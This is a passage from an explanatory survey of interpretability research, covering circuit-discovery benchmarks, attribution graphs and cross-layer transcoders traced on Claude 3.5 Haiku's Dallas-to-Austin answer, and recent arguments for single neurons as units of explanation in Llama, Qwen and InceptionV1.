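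Miller and colleagues conclude that the kind of ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero also removes its contribution to the decision that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the parts that make that decision to pass the test. Replacing the output with its average over similar prompts leaves the decision in place. They confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. Three automatic search methods appeared to miss parts of the correct circuit only because the answer key was based on ablation to zero, while the methods used activations from other inputs. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

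The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone understands the circuit. The evidence for the main heads' roles is stronger because it comes from separate experiments, including the copying test, the altered position signals and the prompts that repeat "Mary".

### The task as a benchmark

Automatic methods have since replaced much of the manual search. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applied the gradient shortcut to edges and found better circuits than earlier programs that ran the actual patches. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, included the Mary-and-John task and also ran it on newer models. For each method, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring edges, varying the number from 0.1 percent of all edges to the full set, and measured the recovered share at each size. The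 method's score is the average distance of those shares from 100 percent, so 0 is best.

| How the parts were scored | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
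| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The version with Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope over five points between the two prompts, did best overall across the benchmark's four tasks. Exact patching scored highest on GPT-2 but did badly on Qwen. Because it is slow, Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit for this task, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than a random ordering did.

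The choice of ablation also mattered here. On GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 when the replacement activations came from a contrasting prompt and 0.29 when they were averages (lower is better). Part of the contrasting prompt's advantage comes from matching the evaluation, which also used contrasting prompts.

Low scores on Llama show that a program can find a compact set of edges that reproduces the behaviour of a model far larger than GPT-2 small. The benchmark doesn't test what the edges do, so the scores don't show whether Llama has name movers or S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, where a small set of heads also wrote directly to the logits, but some of those heads attended to neither name. In much of the newer work, researchers look for learned features instead of assigning one role to each head.

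The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test of whether an AI system can do this kind of research, because an agent that reports the same heads after running experiments may have remembered them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small and cited the published work, which it wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

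## Claude 3.5 Haiku and the capital of Texas: a graph of learned features

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model produces the word in one forward pass without writing out the intermediate step, so readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether it took both steps or had memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the pass in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found evidence for both explanations.

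Studying attention heads would not have been enough to answer this question. The name movers in GPT-2 copied a name already in the prompt, but the Dallas prompt contains neither "Texas" nor "Austin", so the network has to supply them from its weights. Heads also perform many unrelated functions on different texts. Lindsey and colleagues looked for smaller units in the MLPs, which the account of the Mary-and-John circuit had left out.

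### Superposition

The smallest natural unit of an MLP is the neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts.

Two activations can represent three concepts in this way. For example, their directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction and applies ReLU. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products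 are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register at half strength. The scheme works well only if few concepts occur at once. The first activation by itself is polysemantic, because all three concepts affect it.

If concepts are directions spread over many activations, researchers can train a second model to find them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer vector f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

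f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises active entries in f. Each entry of f is a learned feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec gives its direction.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network gets from one point to the next. An MLP's neurons lie between the features before it and those after it, and because these neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one feature depends on all the others. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, with sparse features in between.

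### The cross-layer transcoder

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Dallas study. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, a concept that the network reinforces in ten successive layers would show up as ten features.

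Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer ℓ reads, and y_ℓ the MLP's output. The transcoder first computes its features' activations a_ℓ, then predicts the output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder matrix from features in layer k to the output of layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero.

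Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The second sum runs over all features in all layers, and dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero and then levels off at 1. Raising one feature's input to tanh from 3 to 6 therefore adds less than 0.01 to the sum, while activating another feature with an input of 3 adds almost 1. In effect, the sum is roughly the number of active features. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the transcoder's accuracy and keeping that number low.

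The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small research model with 18 layers, and the largest had an error of about 11.5 percent. They estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

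Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which tokens it makes more likely. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check features on every possible input, and they found that they had mislabelled many by relying on text examples alone. Labels for vaguer concepts are probably even less reliable.

### From a replacement model to a graph

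If the transcoder imitates the MLPs well, it should be able to replace them. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with a "replacement model", which is the 18-layer model with its attention layers intact but every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, so it left out the easiest tokens. Errors also accumulate, because a small error in one layer changes the input to later layers.

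A model that picks a different word half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, with three changes:

- They fix the attention weights at their values in the original model's pass.
- They fix the numbers that normalisation divides by in the same way.
- At every position and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

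The local model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is right, because the error terms would ensure it even if every feature were nonsense. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near one point. It matches the original model on the given input, but the two may differ as soon as someone changes an activation.

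The changes make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. A feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream. These vectors may stay at the same token position or move to a later one through attention heads, which now multiply them by fixed numbers and matrices. A later feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the result. These steps are all linear, and no direct path runs through an MLP because the features have replaced the MLPs. Doubling the first feature's activation therefore doubles its contribution to the second feature's input.

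In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, which sums the effects of all the linear paths from s to t. It is called "virtual" because the original model doesn't store it. The virtual weight is also the slope of the target's input with respect to a_s, so an edge is gradient times input applied between features.

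Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5, and from a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and virtual weight 0.4. An error term contributes −0.2. The three edges are 2, 1.2 and −0.2, and the feature's total input is exactly their sum, 3. If the feature's threshold is 1, the input exceeds it, so the activation is also 3.

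Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If Texas features supply half of the input to "Austin", and Dallas features supply 0.4 of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.2. With all the scaled edges in a matrix A, a single formula adds up the paths of every length:

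B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The program uses absolute values, so a feature that pushes the output up by one path and down by another still counts as influential. In attribution patching, such effects can cancel.

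### Reading the Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles. Most of the "capital" features were active on the word itself, but some also responded to phrases for "capital city" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "Texas" features represented things connected with the state, including its laws and government, but not Dallas or Austin in particular. The researchers put one feature that was active on landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" group because, on this prompt, it mainly raised the logit of "Austin".

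The main connections in the graph are:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| "Dallas", with some help from "state" | "Texas" |
| "capital" | "say a capital" |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin", without passing through "Texas" |

The first three rows form the two-step route, and the last is a shortcut alongside it. Lindsey and colleagues also noticed a late feature that activates when "Austin" is likely to come next but lowers that token's logit. The feature resembles the negative name movers in GPT-2, and its purpose is just as uncertain.

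### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They first suppressed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to −2 times its original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude continued with something other than a capital.

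They then replaced Texas. From the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", they identified a group of California features. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from prompts about four other places:

| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
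|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are the best evidence for the intermediate step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". Later layers must have combined the features for a place with the request for its capital.

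The strengths in the table are a reason for caution. Features for places that are not US states needed activations eight times the normal strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a computation about states. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

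The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. It calculates the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers and then holds them fixed, so the direct effects within that range must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not guarantee. They also chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

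Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. They switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how later features responded. The size of the response had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each layer, so a graph is a better guide to a feature's effects in the next few layers than in much later ones.

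Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt and the other published cases, such as one in which the model plans a rhyme, come from that quarter. These cases show that such mechanisms exist in the model, but not how common they are.

### Why a head looked where it did

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention weights. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that word. Researchers already understood the basic mechanism from work on induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method could be seen as a step backwards here. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year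 the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this. Before softmax, an attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that looks and the one it looks at. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features:

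score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (uₘᵀ W_QK vₙ) + bias and error terms

Features at the first position have activations fₘ and directions uₘ, features at the second have activations gₙ and directions vₙ, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term shows which pair of features made the head attend.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. They did this somewhat on any prompt, and more strongly when the text called for a choice between options.

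This explanation has drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the effects of features through the MLPs are no longer linear. The method also explains each score separately, although softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other word scored low. As with GPT-2's backup heads, other heads compensated when the researchers intervened. They had to alter between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many if they froze the rest.

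### Errors, silent features and features that split

The error terms make the local model exact, but nobody can interpret them. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops wherever it meets one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a scrambled-letter request for malware, it refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This is a serious gap for checking a model's safety, because attempts to get around safeguards often use unusual text, on which a transcoder reproduces the model's computation poorly. The error terms at least show how much of the computation the features have missed, and an explanation without them would look more complete than it was.

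Another problem is that the graph contains only active features. Claude has features for "can't answer this question" that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know that these features are inactive. Gradient methods missed the silent neuron in the two-neuron network because it was inactive too. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect which ones matter. They can find candidates, for example, by comparing the prompt with a similar one about an invented person, such as "Michael Batkin".

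Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several features for different contexts, and larger transcoders split concepts more finely. This is one reason the researchers group features by hand, and someone else might group them differently.

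### A transcoder that skips a step

A transcoder can also predict every MLP output correctly while getting the steps wrong. Consider a network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer's neuron is therefore active only if both pairs differ. That neuron depends entirely on the first layer's results, so the computation has two steps.

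A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs can reproduce both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It learns a first-layer feature for each of the four inputs where i is 1, and these features write the answer directly to the second layer's output. The resulting graph has two separate one-step routes, one from the inputs to the first layer's results and one from the inputs to the answer. Cutting the connection between the layers would destroy the answer in the real network, but the graph doesn't show this dependence.

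The sparsity loss encourages this. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. Concatenated, the two vectors have a length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features with one such vector each would have a combined length of 2. Once tanh has levelled off, the additional vector adds almost nothing to the loss. An ordinary transcoder cannot reduce the loss this way, because its first-layer features can write only to the first layer's output.

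One reply is that a table of answers is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible for the variety of real text. Another is that joining layers can simplify the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the same example shows the risk, because Copenhagen and Denmark features went on to reinforce each other in the ordinary transcoders' graph, and the cross-layer graph does not show this.

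For the Dallas prompt, this makes the shortcut more doubtful than the two-step route. A bias towards skipping steps could produce a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" even if the model always used the intermediate Texas step. The bias would not produce a false Texas step, and the swaps provide separate evidence for that step.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues would also like a single map of how features affect one another on any prompt. The obvious candidate is the part of the virtual weight that does not depend on attention:

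V(s→t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s in the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap, like the three directions in the superposition example. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. These interference weights don't affect what the model does. Many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant share of the very largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

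To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over many tokens. If two features never occur together, their adjusted weight is zero, however large V is. After this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the correction also removes real connections in which one feature suppresses another, because those features are never active together either. It can also make a tiny weight look important if the features often occur together. Graphs of single prompts largely avoid the problem, since an inactive feature has no edges.

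### The same task in plain neurons

All these difficulties come with replacing neurons by learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether that is necessary in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Some used the MLP's output, in which the matrix W₂ has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero before comparing neurons with their features.

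Arora and colleagues first tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The researchers then ranked the neurons with RelP, the relevance-based method that had also worked well on GPT-2's MLPs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right form, and without them that preference almost disappeared. Sparse autoencoders needed a similar number of features, but the comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders.

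The researchers then studied the Dallas question in the version of the model trained for chat. Their program found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Another AI system had written descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions were meaningful. They sorted these into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capitals of other states.

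The match between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and left out more than 90 percent of the neurons. One of the three neurons in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". The interventions are stronger evidence, because they altered the original model and its answers changed as expected. Neurons need no error terms because they are parts of the model itself. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

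Their most striking result involved a single neuron in layer 23, whose description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. On most of these questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This fits a broader argument made in 2026 that superposition had been overstated, although a neuron with a clear role in questions about capitals may still have unrelated roles in other text.

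## A Llama neuron that adds "John": single neurons as units of explanation

Arora and colleagues could often switch Llama's answer from a capital to its state by changing one neuron. Earlier researchers trying to find where a network stores a fact looked at whole layers. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, was causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise makes "Seattle" much less probable. The researchers then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of that probability came back.

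Restoring late-layer activations at the last word of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject also had a strong effect, which came mostly from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject. They then changed the weights of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the conclusion.

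Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning a year later in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For many facts, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer changed the fact. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were easier to edit than others, whatever the tracing showed for a given fact.

This is possible because layers add to a shared stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", and someone edits layer 20 so that it adds 5 to the logit of "Rome". The answer changes to "Rome", even though layer 6 still adds 3 to "Paris". Causal tracing may have correctly identified which activations carried the fact, but a successful edit doesn't show that it did.

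In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied a much smaller unit, the single neuron. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each. Neuron 2760 in layer 28, for example, adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel.

### A gated neuron and its output

The neurons described so far compute one weighted sum and pass it through a nonlinear function. Llama's neurons, like those of most recent language models, compute two weighted sums and multiply them. If x is the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

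a = SiLU(g · x) × (v · x)

where g and v are two learned vectors, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate, because the activation can be large only if g · x is well above zero. The second factor can have either sign.

Suppose g · x is 3 and v · x is −2. SiLU(3) is 2.86, so the activation is −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, SiLU gives −0.14 and the activation is only 0.28. A gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or large negative activation, whereas a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative.

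The neuron then adds to the residual stream

output = a × w

where w is, as in the simpler MLPs, the neuron's fixed column of the last matrix. The rest of the network can change how much of w the neuron adds and with which sign, but it cannot make the neuron add anything else. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the stream to push a model towards some behaviour.

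The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w. Anyone who interpreted the neuron by looking up the tokens that w promotes would get its effect backwards.

A neuron can be described by the texts that activate it or by what it adds to the model's output. Researchers have usually taken the first approach, collecting the texts on which a neuron is most active and looking for a common theme. For the John neuron, those texts include ones about password-cracking software and the New Testament, which have little in common, and the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. But the neuron does the same thing in both cases, which is to add the name "John" where it is likely to come next.

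A fixed output vector can have more than one meaning. If w were the sum of a direction for "John" and a direction for "purple", the neuron would push the model towards both every time. We have to read real neurons' vectors to find out whether they do this.

### The J-lens

For a neuron in the last layer, one could multiply w by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens score highest. Doing the same in earlier layers is the logit lens again, which ignores everything later layers do with the vector. Shone and Dunlap used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

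The J-lens starts from a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and all later ones. For small changes, the relation is linear, so a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand ordinary prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

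To read a vector h from layer ℓ, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and then proceeds as at the end of a normal pass:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. To read a neuron, one replaces h with w or −w. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

Suppose a stream has only two entries, the later layers on average swap them, and the logit of "John" is the first entry of the final stream. A neuron that writes (0, 1) then promotes "John", because the swap turns its output into (1, 0). The logit lens would give "John" a score of 0, and the J-lens would give it a score of 1.

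Because of the averaging, the J-lens shows what a direction tends to do across sentences. This suits a neuron's output vector, which is the same in every sentence, but the lens cannot show how the model used that vector on a particular prompt. It can also identify only concepts that are single tokens, and in roughly the first third of a model its results are mostly noise.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to positions with erratic gradients, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each group, which mostly serves to discard the bad ones. It also uses relevance propagation in the backward pass, as RelP does. It still produces one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens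 did.

### What Llama's neurons add

Researchers had three main reasons for no longer using single neurons as units of explanation. A neuron often activates on unrelated texts, the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap rechecked each reason by reading neurons' output vectors with the J-lens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

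In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is strong evidence against mixtures like "John" and "purple". It does not rule out a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since the two would not be added at once. Reading the vectors with the J-lens also favours concepts with one-word names.

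Moving a neuron's output to a different layer tests the second reason. If each layer used its own coordinates, a vector that means "John" in layer 28 would be meaningless in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This can be true even though the J-lens corrects for changes between layers, if those changes are gradual over most of the network. Gradual change would also explain why the logit lens worked tolerably on some models and failed on others.

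The third reason still partly holds. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are distributed. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and the model reached the answer by several routes that people could interpret. No single neuron holds the author of the fourth Gospel. The John neuron is one contributor to that answer, and it would be just as useful for a question about John Lennon.

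The existence of several routes to an answer may also help explain why editing and tracing disagreed. Restoring one route can bring the answer back even if that route is not the best place for an edit.

A network can store facts in a shared set of weights without mixing them up. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such an MLP from a formula, with no training. In the simplest Hebbian memory, each fact is a pair of vectors, a key k for the subject and a value u for the answer, and the weight matrix is the sum of the products u kᵀ over all facts. Multiplying this matrix by one subject's key (scaled to length 1) returns that subject's answer, plus interference from any other keys that overlap with it. Each fact contributes to every weight, and an edit adds one more product to the sum.

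Garcia and colleagues' construction stores F facts using a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Picking one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, so storing 1,024 such facts takes at least 10,240 bits. Earlier studies had found that trained language models come close to this rate, so the construction is a plausible model of how they store facts, though a trained MLP could reach the same efficiency by another method.

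### Goodfire's study of Qwen

Two weeks before Shone and Dunlap, the interpretability company Goodfire published a larger case for neurons as units of explanation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This model also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

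They first asked how many neurons matter on a given token. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range.

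If weak activations have little effect, the older evidence against neurons as units of explanation is less convincing, because a long list of unrelated texts on which a neuron is weakly active is poor evidence of its role in the computation.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic by any standard.

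AI research agents wrote a description of each neuron in plain language after running experiments on it. The descriptions went through three tests:

| Test | What the description had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Let a judge model tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to replace them | 73% of the restorable damage recovered |
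| Synthesis | Guide the writing of new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Suppose switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation under the rules of the test would lower it again by 0.008. A simulation score of 73 percent means that activations predicted from the neuron's description lower the loss by about 0.0058, which is 73 percent of 0.008.

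Detection is the easiest of the three. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" separates the right passages from random text even if the neuron responds only to Colorado's weather. The synthesis test is harder to pass by luck, because the text is new and has to beat an enormous collection. But it confirms only what the description includes, so a description that misses a neuron's rare second function would still pass. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron that occasionally has to do with tornadoes.

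### The argument from InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the larger claim behind these studies in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that networks were never tangled in the way researchers believed. According to the essay, the belief in superposition rested heavily on InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence.

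If superposition made InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret, the network must have had too few neurons for its concepts. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The new version had no more neurons than the original, so a shortage of neurons can't have made the original ones hard to interpret.

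He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused mixing, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to read. Instead, they stayed readable, and their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had several for different kinds of car. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, mentions a similar result from the essay, that neurons also seemed to remain interpretable when Cammarata forced layers to use very few of them.

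Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known example of superposition, in which a car detector in InceptionV1 feeds into a set of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination to recover the car, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

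His alternative explanation for odd neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function, gains related ones, and then gains others related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who examines the neuron only after training, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is less controlled. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main function, another 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the difference. A neuron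 associated with the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated functions until someone noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". A tool that analyzed only the preceding text had missed this.

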